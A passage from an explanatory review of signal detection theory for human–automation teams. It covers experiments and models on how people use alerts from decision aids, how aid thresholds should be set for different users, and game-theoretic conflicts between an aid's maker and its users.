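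The coin-tosser accepts half of the good advice and half of the bad. A person with Bartlett and McCarley's average cutoffs would accept 65% of the good and 19% of the bad, and a person with the ideal cutoffs would accept 92% of the good and 47% of the bad. So even someone who uses this aid ideally will give in nearly half the time when it wrongly disagrees with them, which may look like gullibility to anyone who reviews only the cases where the aid was wrong.

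To tell the strategies apart, an experimenter has to know how strong the person's evidence was on each trial, which is possible in a task with numbers. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used one version of such a task to study attention without an aid. Each trial shows four three-digit readings from one of two overlapping normal distributions, and the person judges whether they came from the signal distribution. The experimenter can then plot how often people answer "signal" at each average reading, which gives an S-shaped curve.

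If an alert moves the person's cutoff, the curve shifts sideways and the errors remain concentrated near the cutoff. If the person obeys some alerts regardless of the readings, the bottom of the curve rises, because they sometimes answer "signal" when the readings clearly indicate noise. Lapses of attention can also raise the bottom of the curve, so the experimenter has to compare this curve with the same person's curve without an aid.

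Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, used a task of this kind in two experiments, with an easier version for some participants and a harder one for others. They compared three models, in which people shift their cutoffs, sometimes obey the aid regardless of their own evidence, or choose at random between shifting and obeying on each trial. The third model fitted best, so people seem to lose accuracy both by shifting too little on some trials and by obeying the aid on others.

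This is better evidence than the tie in the dot experiments, though choosing between the strategies at random on every trial is only one way to combine them. People might instead obey the aid when their attention has wandered, which would be a sensible way to use the aid.

### X-ray images and rare targets

People seem to use aids even less efficiently when they search a crowded image, which is harder than judging the colour of dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without a text verdict from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results came closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of those considered. Performance was similar across three experiments that varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be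 about the target, and how common knives were. As with the dots, matching a rule's sensitivity does not show that people were following it.

In Zhou's subway study, students whose aid gave a plain "Danger" or "Safe" had a higher d′ than the aid alone, by about 70% when the aid was right 70% of the time, 41% when it was right 80% of the time and 11% when it was right 90% of the time. This seems more encouraging, but the study had no condition without an aid, so nobody can tell how close each student and aid came to the best d′ they could have reached together. The percentages would fall as the aid improved even if every student used it perfectly.

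When the 90% aid used four graded messages instead of two, the average d′ fell to 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. Each of these averages comes from only six students. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the aid, assuming that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. This exclusion makes the pairs look better, because a person can also be less accurate than a good aid by doubting it too much.

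Targets are far rarer in practice than in most of these experiments. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, fewer than 1% of screening cases typically contain a cancer. People miss a disproportionate share of rare targets because they become more reluctant to report one. Some of this reluctance is appropriate, because η rises as targets become rarer.

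Poor use of an aid is also harder to recognise when signals are rare. If one case in a hundred contains a signal, only 12% of the alerts from an aid that is right 93% of the time are correct. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold after an alert is 7.5, so a person should still dismiss most alerts. The best gap between the two log thresholds is 5.2, the same as when signals are common, but measuring a person's actual gap takes far more cases because so few contain a signal.

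Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, gave people at least 800 trials of a speeded judgement, with signals either rare or as common as noise. The aid improved sensitivity, but participants worked less efficiently with it when response times were included. Their results also depended strongly on which display they had used first. In a simulated search for rare cancers, *The message matters* found that changing a binary aid's message changed how many cancers people detected. Both results suggest that an engineer should measure how people respond to the actual display rather than assume they will respond the same way to any aid with the same error rates.

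### Setting the aid for the person who will use it

An engineer who knows how people respond to an aid can set it accordingly, even if they respond badly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) states the general aim as choosing the recommendations that lead to the best human decisions, and describes this as hard when nobody is sure how people will respond. With a single threshold to set, the engineer can measure the person's four rates and put them into the aid's equation.

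Take the earlier case in which both members have a d′ of 2 and η is 9, because one case in ten contains a signal and the errors are equally bad. The engineer has set the aid's cutoff at 1.10, where it would be best alone. The screener moves both log thresholds only half as far from ln η as Bayes' rule requires. A trial run would then find these rates:

| | Screener's hit rate | Screener's false-alarm rate |
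|---|---|---|
| After an alert | 76.2% | 9.9% |
| After no alert | 40.2% | 1.2% |

The aid's best threshold for this screener is

η_A = 9 × (0.099 − 0.012) / (0.762 − 0.402) = 2.17

which is a cutoff of 0.39. The aid's hit rate rises from 46% to 73% and its false-alarm rate from 1.8% to 8.3%. If the screener's four rates stay the same, the pair's wrong decisions fall from 5.6% to 5.1% of cases. Teaching the screener to use ideal cutoffs with the old setting would also have reduced them to 5.1%, and would probably have been harder.

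The result depends on the screener's strategy. If the screener instead obeys the aid on a random half of cases and ignores it on the rest, an alert changes the answer in half of the noise cases and half of the signal cases, so the fraction in the equation is 1 and η_A equals η. The aid should stay at 1.10, because it in effect decides half of the cases alone. If the screener mixes shifting and obeying, the best setting would lie between 0.39 and 1.10 in this example.

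In the first example, if the screener learns the aid's new error rates and again shifts half as far as they should, wrong decisions rise from 5.1% to 5.3%, and the pair loses about 40% of the gain.

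## Experiments that change the aid's threshold

The benefit of changing an aid's threshold depends on how people react to the new setting. Engineers who calculate the benefit have to assume that reaction, but experimenters can observe it by giving people an aid with different thresholds. The most direct test of setting the human's and the aid's thresholds together is a driving experiment by Lehto and colleagues, who compared the best threshold for a warning system working alone with the threshold from the team model.

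### Ten drivers, three thresholds

Ten people drove a simulator and earned money for safe overtaking decisions. A collision avoidance system worked out the probability that the gap in oncoming traffic was too short, and warned the driver when this probability exceeded a threshold.

If p is this probability, the rule for a lone detector is to warn when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

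The prior odds do not appear because p already includes them. For a team, the right-hand side must be multiplied by (F₁ − F₀)/(D₁ − D₀), as in the aid's equation. Suppose a dangerous attempt to overtake is nine times as bad as a needless wait. The system alone should then warn whenever p is above 10%. If its warnings change the driver's decision for three times as large a share of the safe gaps as of the dangerous ones, the team's threshold is 25%. These numbers are illustrative, but the two thresholds in the experiment differed in the same direction.

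| Threshold | System's misses | System's false alarms | Drivers' performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | All dangerous gaps | None | Worst |
| Best for the system alone | None | Frequent | Better |
| Best for the team | Some | None | Best |

With the team threshold, every warning was correct, so the drivers should always have obeyed them and used their own judgement only when there was no warning. With the lone-system threshold, they could trust the absence of a warning completely, but had to judge whether each warning was justified. Four of the ten drivers occasionally ignored a warning in this condition and made a risky attempt to overtake. Lehto and colleagues suggest that earlier false alarms may have been the reason.

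The result matches a prediction the model made in advance, and the payments gave drivers a clear reason to decide well. But ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate. If four of the ten ignore some warnings, the proportion among all drivers could be from about 12% to 74%. Testing three thresholds also can't show where the best one lies, since another setting with few false alarms might have worked just as well.

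A larger experiment of the same design would not show why the team threshold performed better. Drivers may already have recognised many of the dangerous gaps, which is the model's explanation, or false alarms may have made them distrust the system, which the model leaves out. Both explanations favour a stricter system here. A better test would use a case where the model's best threshold for the aid is more lenient than a lone detector's, as in the subway calculation. If distrust is the cause, the stricter aid should still perform better there.

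Lehto and Papastavrou's model had already been tested once, in 1995, with six participants. Their behaviour changed with the warning level in ways consistent with the model. This supports the model's description of how people respond to a warning, but it doesn't show which threshold is best for the team.

### When more false alarms help

Wickens and Colcombe got the opposite result with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a display in the corner of the screen showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half of them were on course to come too close. An automated alert helped the pilots spot these conflicts, but it was wrong in about a quarter of cases.

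Twelve pilots had a neutral version of the alert, with ten misses and ten false alarms in every 80 aircraft. Another twelve had a lenient version, with four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with the lenient version were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with an average d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. They also steered better, with a tracking error about 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better steering to fewer misses, which let pilots spend less time checking the traffic display.

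The improvement in detection is too large to come from the threshold alone. The lenient alert had a d′ of 1.54. If its evidence was independent of the pilots', the ceiling formula implies that they needed a d′ of at least 3.0 on their own to reach 3.38 with it. Pilots that good would not have scored 1.89 with the neutral alert unless that alert made them much worse. Either the two groups differed in ability, or the pilots with the lenient alert got better evidence. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that these pilots turned to the traffic display later, when it was easier to see whether two aircraft would come too close. But they found slower responses only in some conditions, and they say the improvement remains partly unexplained.

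The steering result shows why a second task can favour a lenient aid. Suppose a pilot looks at the traffic only after an alert. The pilot then never responds without an alert, so D₀ and F₀ are both zero and the aid's best threshold becomes η × F₁/D₁. If the pilot recognises 90% of the conflicts and misjudges 10% of the harmless aircraft after an alert, the best threshold is one ninth of η. It is this low because the pilot can dismiss a false alert after a glance but has no chance to correct a miss.

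Glances also take time away from flying. If each error costs 1 and each glance costs k, the best threshold is

η_A = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × (F₁ + k) / (D₁ − k)

With one conflict in ten aircraft, the aid's threshold is 1 if glances carry no penalty, 1.6 if the penalty for a glance is 5% of the penalty for an error, and 9 if it is 40%, the same threshold as for an aid working alone. Whether a busy person needs a more lenient aid therefore depends on the penalty for each interruption.

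In the driving experiment, the people deciding whether to overtake had to consider the gap anyway, and they gave up a safe chance to pass if they obeyed an unnecessary warning. A distracted driver's position is more like the pilots'. In simulator experiments for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, an early warning of a rear-end collision helped distracted drivers react faster and avoid more crashes than a late warning or none. Warning early usually requires a lenient threshold. Jones and Hansman explain in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, and that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust.

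The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the signals are. About 70% of the lenient alerts in the flying experiment were correct, because half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. If one aircraft in a hundred were, about 2% of alerts would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about extending their result to more extreme settings, where pilots might stop responding promptly.

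### What false alarms do to trust

People who lose trust in an aid may ignore its alerts, or they may check more. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid indicated whether a 3 was present, and the students could either answer at once or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an error by more than ten percentage points.

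One aid was right in 80% of its alerts and 80% of its "no target" verdicts. A false-alarm-prone aid was right in 60% of its alerts and 80% of its "no target" verdicts, and a miss-prone aid was right in 80% and 60%, respectively. Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

In the cancer version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid often checked both its alerts and its "no target" verdicts, even though its "no target" verdicts were as reliable as the neutral aid's. In the tissue version, students with the same aid checked least of all, although the points were the same. Students with the miss-prone aid mainly checked its "no target" verdicts, which were less reliable than its alerts. False alarms may therefore make people doubt an aid's "no target" verdicts as well as its alerts, at least when a miss seems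 dangerous. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the interaction between type of aid, type of verdict and framing was not statistically significant.

Only the comparison between the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids isolates the effect of the threshold, because the neutral aid also appears to be more sensitive than the other two. If half of the pictures contained the target, the predictive values imply a d′ of about 1.7 for the neutral aid and 1.0 for each of the others.

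More false alarms can also affect how people search. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) cites a 2001 mammography study by Zheng and colleagues in which more false prompts led readers to miss more possible cancers in the areas without prompts. At some settings, readers did better without the aid.

A strict aid can lead to fewer misses than a lenient one, because operators lose trust in an aid whose alerts are often false. Suppose one case in ten contains a signal and the aid has a d′ of 2. The operator has no other evidence and acts on alerts about as often as they are correct. With a lenient cutoff of −0.5, the aid catches 93% of signals, but only a quarter of its alerts are correct, so the operator acts on 23% of signals. With a strict cutoff of 1.10, the aid catches only 46% of signals, but 74%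 of its alerts are correct, so the operator acts on 34% of signals.

This operator would do better to follow every alert from the strict aid. Since all the lenient aid's alerts look the same, acting on a random quarter of them makes no sense, however misses and false alarms are weighted. But an engineer who can't change the operator's habit would still prevent more misses by making the aid stricter.

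### Alarms with more than one threshold

An alarm with two thresholds can give a mild warning when the evidence is weak and an urgent one when it is strong. This seems to avoid the choice between missing signals and giving false alarms. The two warnings can also come in sequence, with a caution first and an alarm if the danger grows.

Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level version of each of their alerts. The visual alert turned red for a likely conflict and amber for a possible one, and in the auditory alert a synthetic voice said "conflict" or "traffic". Neither version improved detection overall. With the neutral threshold, the extra level made steering slightly worse, especially with the visual alert. It also slowed responses when steering was difficult but sped them up when steering was easy.

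The middle level contained very little information, which may be why it didn't help. The table shows how many times more probable each output was for a conflict than for harmless traffic, calculated from Wickens and Colcombe's counts. A value of 1 would mean the output was no evidence either way.

| Output | Neutral threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels: alert | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Two levels: no alert | 0.31 | 0.17 |
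| Three levels: conflict | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Three levels: possible conflict | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Three levels: no alert | 0.30 | 0.16 |

With the lenient threshold, a conflict was almost as likely after an amber display as before it, and a red display was no stronger evidence of a conflict than an ordinary alert. The pilots had an extra message to interpret but little reason to decide differently. An amber display could have been useful as a prompt to look at the aircraft, but any such benefit was too small in this experiment to outweigh the drawbacks.

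Other experiments have had better results. Wickens and Colcombe note that the likelihood displays tested by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz led to better decisions when the tracking task was difficult, though tracking itself did not improve. They also cite a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes in which graded visual alerts made people more accurate at a search task when they had no second task. An alarm's usefulness therefore depends less on the number of levels than on how much the levels differ in the strength of their evidence and how much attention people can spare for them.

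Operators can also simplify a multi-level alarm by ignoring its weaker warnings and acting on all the stronger ones, and they often do this when there are four levels. The team then performs as if the aid had a single, stricter threshold, which the engineer could have set directly. To show that people use the extra information, an experiment therefore has to compare the multi-level alarm with a strict two-level alarm as well as a lenient one.

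### Letting users choose

Many aids let the user choose the threshold. Gadala and colleagues report that one commercial aid for detecting breast cancer offers nine combinations of settings, and that some manufacturers provide adjustable thresholds without guidance on how to choose them.

Botzer and colleagues tested how well people choose an aid's threshold in a simpler problem than joint setting. Students in a simulated factory decided whether to make or reject each product, using only the aid's red or green cue. They set the aid's threshold and could change it after every ten products. Because they had no other evidence, their best strategy was to set the threshold to η and always follow the cue.

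One group saw the aid's hit and false-alarm rates for each threshold they considered. A second group saw the aid's predictive values, which are the probabilities that a red or green cue would be correct. A third group saw neither. In both experiments, with 72 and 57 students, the group that saw predictive values lost the fewest points per product, and the group that saw no information lost the most.

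The next table shows how far the average log threshold moved, and how far it should have moved, when faults became rarer or when false alarms replaced misses as the more heavily penalized error.

| Change | Best shift | Group with predictive values | Group with hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fall from 85% to 15% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| False alarms become costlier, first experiment | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
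| Faults fall from 85% to 30% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| False alarms become costlier, second experiment | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Predictive values helped people respond correctly to the frequency of faults, but did not help them take account of costs. When asked about their strategy, students often said they looked for a threshold at which one of the displayed probabilities was about 95% and the other about 85%. This rule works quite well with predictive values when the frequency of faults matters most, because predictive values change with that frequency. It works badly when costs matter, because many of the alerts may then be wrong even at the best threshold.

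Botzer and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen in which participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time but still performed almost as well as people whose system automatically used the best threshold. This is less surprising if the cost changed as little near the best threshold as it did in the earlier examples.

Setting the aid's threshold is harder for users who have evidence of their own, because they also need to know how their decisions change after an alert. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) identifies two obstacles. Users have difficulty working out the right threshold, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and difficulty collecting the information they would need.

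Rare signals make both obstacles worse. A screener might check 1,000 bags a day, one of which contains a prohibited item. Changing the aid's false-alarm rate from 6% to 20% raises false alarms from about 60 a day to 200, which the screener will notice on the first day. The change may also raise the hit rate from 75% to 90%. To have a good chance of detecting that improvement, the screener would need to see about 100 prohibited items at each setting, which would take 200 days in total. Someone would also have to report every item the aid missed. A screener who adjusts the aid from experience will therefore notice the extra false alarms from a lenient threshold long before the extra hits.

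### Fitting the threshold to the person

An organisation can collect the information that an individual user lacks, and could use it to set the aid's threshold differently for different people. The equations imply that the best threshold depends on the person's ability. Suppose the aid has a d′ of 2, one case in ten contains a signal, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The best settings for the aid, when people use ideal cutoffs, are as follows.

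| Human's d′ | Aid's best cutoff | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 54% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 71% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 78% | 11% |

A more capable person should have a more lenient aid, because they can dismiss more of its false alarms. If signals are common enough or misses serious enough that η is below 1, the more capable person should have a stricter aid.

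An operator's ability can also change how often signals occur. Gadala and colleagues cite Meyer and Bitan's *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002), whose title describes a consequence of Bayes' rule. A skilled operator prevents many faults before the alarm could detect them, so a larger share of the remaining alerts are false. Suppose an alarm has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If faults occur in 10% of periods, half of its alerts are correct. If a more skilled operator keeps faults down to 2%, only 16% are correct. When errors are equally bad, η rises from 9 to 49, so the alarm should be stricter. But a skilled operator can also dismiss false alarms, which is a reason to make the alarm more lenient, so the designer has to work out which effect is larger.

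Gadala and colleagues describe a similar conflict for collision warnings. Novice drivers miss more dangers, which is a reason to give them a more sensitive system. But a more sensitive system also gives more false alarms, and novices may brake suddenly at false alarms that an expert would ignore. Only measurements can settle which effect matters more.

In a test of the idea, 47 participants used a simulated spell-checker to correct two easy passages and two difficult ones within a time limit. The sensitive version of the checker highlighted every misspelling but also many correct words. In one easy passage, it marked all 13 misspellings and nine correct words, while the stricter version marked seven misspellings and three correct words. Both versions therefore made nine errors, but the sensitive version's were all false alarms, while the stricter version's were six misses and three false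 alarms.

On average, the aid's threshold made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive version and 7.5 with the stricter one, and about 12 in a difficult passage with either. But the better editors left 30% fewer errors in the easy passages with the sensitive version, while the weaker editors did better there with the stricter one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive version, and the threshold hardly affected the better editors.

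The results for the easy passages fit the pattern in the table above, since misspellings were rare among all the words and the more capable people benefited from the more lenient aid. In the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the lenient aid, which does not fit the pattern. Harder material reduces everyone's sensitivity, so the model would favour a stricter aid. The model assumes that people examine every case, but a highlighted word also shows an editor where to look, and this may matter more in a difficult text.

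The evidence that ability and threshold interact is less solid than a reader might infer from the 30%. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests for this interaction, combining two measures of ability, two definitions of an error and two levels of difficulty. Only one was significant (p = 0.04), and it measured ability by the errors people left in the same four passages, so the same mistakes counted towards both the ability score and the result. With a separate dictation test as the measure of ability, the p-value was 0.098. The evidence that the best threshold depends on ability and difficulty *together* is stronger, since three of four tests were significant and the fourth came close.

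The participants could not have found their own best setting by choosing the version they preferred. Among the 35 who had a preference, no more people than expected by chance preferred the version with which they had made fewer errors. Better spellers were no more likely to prefer that version, and neither were people for whom the difference between the two versions was large.

Gadala and colleagues recommend that suppliers and employers test each aid with representative users and tasks, and derive guidelines from the results. A trucking company could use such guidelines to set its drivers' collision warnings. Testing each person separately would often take too long. For the earlier screener who shifts too little, retuning the aid reduced wrong decisions from 5.6% to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small by counting errors, an employer would need about 32,000 cases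 at each setting. A more practical method would be to measure each person's ability in a short test, and choose the threshold from the results of many people with similar scores.

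## When the human and the aid's designer want different things

A trucking company that sets its drivers' collision warnings may weigh errors differently from the drivers, because the company pays for crashes while the drivers put up with the needless alerts. The equations so far use one cost-and-prior ratio, η, for both sides. If their ratios differ, the two sides no longer share a single expected cost to minimise. The problem becomes a game in which the aid's designer chooses its threshold, the user chooses the two contingent cutoffs, and each player's best choice depends on what the other does.

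### When both sides share one payoff

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the maker and the user have the same costs, a Nash equilibrium is the same thing as a person-by-person optimal solution. The joint optimum is always an equilibrium, but there can also be poor equilibria, such as an aid that always alerts and a user who ignores it.

The order of moves can rule out the poor outcomes. In a *leader–follower game* (or Stackelberg game), the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and responds. If the maker leads and can predict how the user will respond to each setting of the aid, the maker can compare all the settings and choose the best, which gives the joint optimum. In the earlier example with three groups of cases, the alternating method got stuck because both thresholds had to change at once. A maker who leads avoids this problem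 by changing the aid's threshold, knowing that the user will then adjust theirs.

This requires the user to know the new setting and respond to it well. The experiments on contingent cutoffs give reason to doubt that users will respond well.

### A maker who fears misses

Now let the payoffs differ. Write η_M for the maker's ratio and η_H for the human user's. The coupled equations keep their form, with each side's own ratio in place of η. The user's thresholds are

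after an alert: η₁ = η_H × P_F / P_D

after no alert: η₀ = η_H × (1 − P_F) / (1 − P_D)

and the aid's best threshold for the maker is

η_A = η_M × (F₁ − F₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

Suppose one case in ten contains a signal and both members have a d′ of 2. The user loses one unit per miss or false alarm, so η_H is 9. The maker is liable for misses and loses nine units per miss and one per false alarm, so η_M is 1. The table gives the outcomes per 1,000 cases.

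| | Aid's cutoff | False alarms | Misses | User's loss | Maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 16.1 | 53.9 | 70 | 501 |
| Best setting for the user | 0.45 | 14.2 | 32.5 | 47 | 307 |
| Maker leads and keeps to the setting | 0.25 | 15.0 | 32.1 | 47 | 304 |
| Nash equilibrium | −1.45 | 17.2 | 46.6 | 64 | 436 |

Both sides lose in the equilibrium, and the maker loses heavily by its own standards. At the user's best setting, the maker's loss is 307. If the user's cutoffs stay fixed, the maker can reduce its loss to 219 by lowering the aid's cutoff to −0.65, but this raises the user's loss to 75, which is worse than having no aid. Once the user learns that alerts are now weaker evidence and discounts them, the maker's loss rises to 359. The maker's best reply is to lower the cutoff again, and the user discounts the alerts further. This continues until the aid alerts for 67% of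 harmless cases and 99% of signals, so an alert barely changes what the user does.

A maker who commits in advance avoids this. The maker's best cutoff is then 0.25, close to the one the user prefers, even though one weighs a miss nine times as heavily as the other. The maker would gain little from a more lenient setting because the user would undo most of its effect.

The two outcomes differ only in whether the maker can go back on its choice. A maker is committed if the device has a fixed, certified threshold, but one that can retune the software remotely has a reason to make it more lenient each time users have learned to trust it. If users adapt slowly, the maker's first results will look like a success.

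### When the informed side prefers silence

Disagreement can also lead the side with the information to withhold it. Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, study a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who must decide whether there is a signal. The sender chooses how different to make two transmissions, one for when there is a signal and one for when there isn't, and the channel adds noise. In effect, the sender chooses the receiver's d′, up to a limit set by the available power.

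When the sender and receiver share costs and beliefs, the sender always makes the transmissions as different as possible, provided the receiver has any reason to use them. When their costs differ, a sender who leads may prefer to transmit nothing useful. For example, a receiver with a ratio of 9 would always answer "no signal" if left uninformed. If the clearest possible transmission gives a d′ of 2, this receiver would find 46% of signals with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, so the hit rate is about 26 times the false-alarm rate. A sender whose own ratio is above 26 is better off transmitting nothing useful, because to that sender the extra false alarms outweigh the extra hits. An alarm company that pays a fine for every needless callout could be in this position.

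In this model, a sender who minds misses more than the receiver does has no such motive and transmits as clearly as possible. The maker in the previous example did damage by shifting the aid's threshold, but this sender can change only how clear the message is.

Opposed interests have a more abrupt effect. Suppose both sides agree on how common signals are and the receiver considers both kinds of error equally bad, but the sender shares the receiver's interests only with some probability. The paper's conditions then imply that the sender sends the clearest message possible if that probability is above one half, and sends nothing useful if it is below.

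Sarıtas and colleagues conclude that small differences in costs or beliefs can upset the leader–follower solution near the shared-payoff case, but not the Nash equilibrium. Their formulas indicate that if the best available transmission is very weak, even a slight disagreement is enough to stop the leader from informing the receiver. For a transmission of any given strength, though, the leader will still inform the receiver if the disagreement is small enough.

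### Advice that is costly to overrule

An aid can also create a conflict of interest by changing the user's payoffs, as when a screener gets into more trouble for a miss after overruling an alert. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds this effect to a leader–follower model. The designer cares only about the final decision, but the user suffers an extra loss for an error made against the recommendation. This loss may come from audits or public blame. It may also be psychological, if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

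In terms of thresholds, let b₁ be the extra loss for a miss after an alert, as a fraction of the ordinary cost of a miss. Let b₀ be the extra loss for a false alarm after no alert, as a fraction of the ordinary cost of a false alarm. The user's thresholds become

η₁ = η × (P_F / P_D) / (1 + b₁)

η₀ = η × [(1 − P_F) / (1 − P_D)] × (1 + b₀)

If errors made by going against the aid's advice count double, the two thresholds each move by a factor of 2 in opposite directions, and the gap between their logarithms widens by ln 4, or 1.39. The user then follows the aid more often than the evidence justifies.

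McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the consequences with an example. The user and the aid each observe a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the case is dangerous if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 3 and a false alarm a loss of 1.

- Without an aid, the user should answer "signal" above 0.25, at an average cost of 0.375 per case.
- With an aid that alerts above 0.5, the user's cutoffs are 0.125 after an alert and 0.625 after no alert, and the average cost halves to 0.188.
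- If blame for overruling an alert is so severe that the user obeys every alert, the cost rises to 0.219.
- A designer who foresees this should raise the aid's cutoff to 0.57, which reduces the cost to 0.214.

The designer's correction follows a general rule: under some regularity conditions, and for small extra losses, the designer should give a recommendation less often if overruling it brings a larger loss. In this example, though, the correction recovers only about a seventh of what was lost to the blame. Adding a neutral output for doubtful cases, which carries no blame either way, helps far more and lowers the cost to 0.136. Part of that gain comes from having another message, since a neutral output would also lower the cost for a user who felt no extra blame, from 0.188 to 0.125.

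An aid can even make a user's decisions worse. Suppose signal and noise are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally bad. If a user with a d′ of 2 never contradicts an aid with a d′ of 1, the pair is wrong in 30.9% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the user alone.

McLaughlin and Spiess always describe the extra adherence as inefficient, but this assumes a user who would otherwise weigh the advice correctly. The participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments left a gap of about 2.5 between their log thresholds instead of the ideal 5.2, so an extra 1.39 would have brought them closer to the ideal. An experiment would be needed to show whether blame has that effect on people who respond too little to costs. The model has some support from a 2023 study by Albright, cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

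### Two people watching for the same danger

Most experiments on detection games have used two people rather than a person and a designer. Erev, Gopher and colleagues (1995) analysed a "safety problem" in *Toward a generalization of signal detection theory to n-person games*. Two observers watch for the same danger, and either one can prevent the accident. The arrangement is parallel because neither observer sees the other's verdict before answering.

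Suppose each observer pays for their own false alarms and an accident harms both. A miss then matters only if the partner misses too. If the partner's hit rate is D, the best threshold is no longer η but

η / (1 − D)

A partner who catches 80% of signals therefore raises the other's best threshold fivefold. The partner reasons in the same way, so both become less willing to report a signal.

With a d′ of 2 and an η of 1, an observer working alone would catch 84% of signals. In equilibrium, each of two such observers catches 67%, and between them they catch 89%. If each also counted the harm to the other, both would choose a lower cutoff, and between them they would catch 94%. So some of the shift to a higher cutoff is sensible, because a second observer makes each miss less serious, but the rest is free-riding.

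The less capable observer shifts more. If one observer has a d′ of 2 and the other a d′ of 1, the stronger still catches 83% of signals in equilibrium. The weaker catches only 10%, compared with 69% when working alone, because its evidence is rarely strong enough to justify the risk of a false alarm when the partner will probably respond anyway.

Erev and colleagues tested the predictions with 28 pairs of people who classified letters. As predicted, participants were less likely to detect critical signals when they shared responsibility, and the size of the shift depended on their sensitivity. The results followed the model's general trends, which is weaker evidence than a match with the predicted cutoffs would be.

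Participants are unlikely to have calculated an equilibrium. Erev and colleagues offered a simpler explanation based on the law of effect, the principle that people repeat actions that have led to good outcomes. In such a model, a person uses one of a range of cutoffs on each trial, and becomes more likely to use it again after a good outcome and less likely after a bad one. The person does not need to know anything about the partner's payoffs, sensitivity or reasoning. If the partner prevents most accidents, a strict cutoff will usually lead to good outcomes, and the person will drift towards it. Simulated learners reproduced the experimental results, and the same model works for one person alone.

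The learning account, unlike the equilibrium, predicts that people will adjust slowly, because accidents are rare and outcomes depend partly on luck. Gopher, Itkin-Webman and colleagues (2000) tested this in two experiments in *The effect of shared responsibility and competition in perceptual games*. Pairs of participants ran a simulated production process under different payoff rules, and each tried to produce as much as possible while avoiding costly accidents. Participants adjusted to the incentives slowly, at a rate that reinforcement learning among cutoffs could approximate. Telling participants about the game in advance changed their behaviour at first but did not alter the overall pattern.

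A short trial can therefore mislead the maker of an aid. In the example of the maker who feared misses, the trial would show the maker's loss falling from 307 to 219 but would end before users had learned to discount the alerts. Instructions that explain the new setting might speed up the adjustment, but the influence of instructions did not last in the experiments by Gopher and colleagues.

### When one player is a machine

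A machine with a fixed rule does not change its cutoff when it has a partner. The human therefore faces an ordinary one-person decision with altered payoffs, and reinforcement learning only has to find the best response to a partner that stays the same. In the safety problem, suppose a machine replaces one of the two equal observers and keeps the cutoff that would be best if it worked alone. The human should then require even stronger evidence before raising an alarm than with a human partner, and will catch only 53% of signals. The machine still catches 84%, so at least one of them catches 93%, compared with 89% for two people. However, the machine's false-alarm rate stays at 16% instead of falling to the 6% of a person in equilibrium.

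The designer still makes a strategic decision, but makes it before people use the aid. A designer who tests the aid with attentive volunteers and assumes they will stay attentive has in effect mispredicted how people will respond to it. The designer should compare the settings after people have got used to each one.

### Different beliefs about how common signals are

The maker and the user of an aid can agree completely about costs and still play a game, because η also depends on the odds against a signal. A maker who believes signals are nine times as common as the user does will choose the same threshold as one who minds misses nine times as much as the user does, although the belief, unlike the preference, can be wrong.

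A wrong belief about how often signals occur can improve decisions. In the chain of decision-makers that Rhim and Goyal studied, an open-minded adviser helps the last member, even though each member tries only to minimise their own risk of error. In one example, d′ is 1, both kinds of error are equally bad, and 70% of cases contain a signal. The last member does best if the first acts as if that share were 62% and the last acts as if it were 77%.

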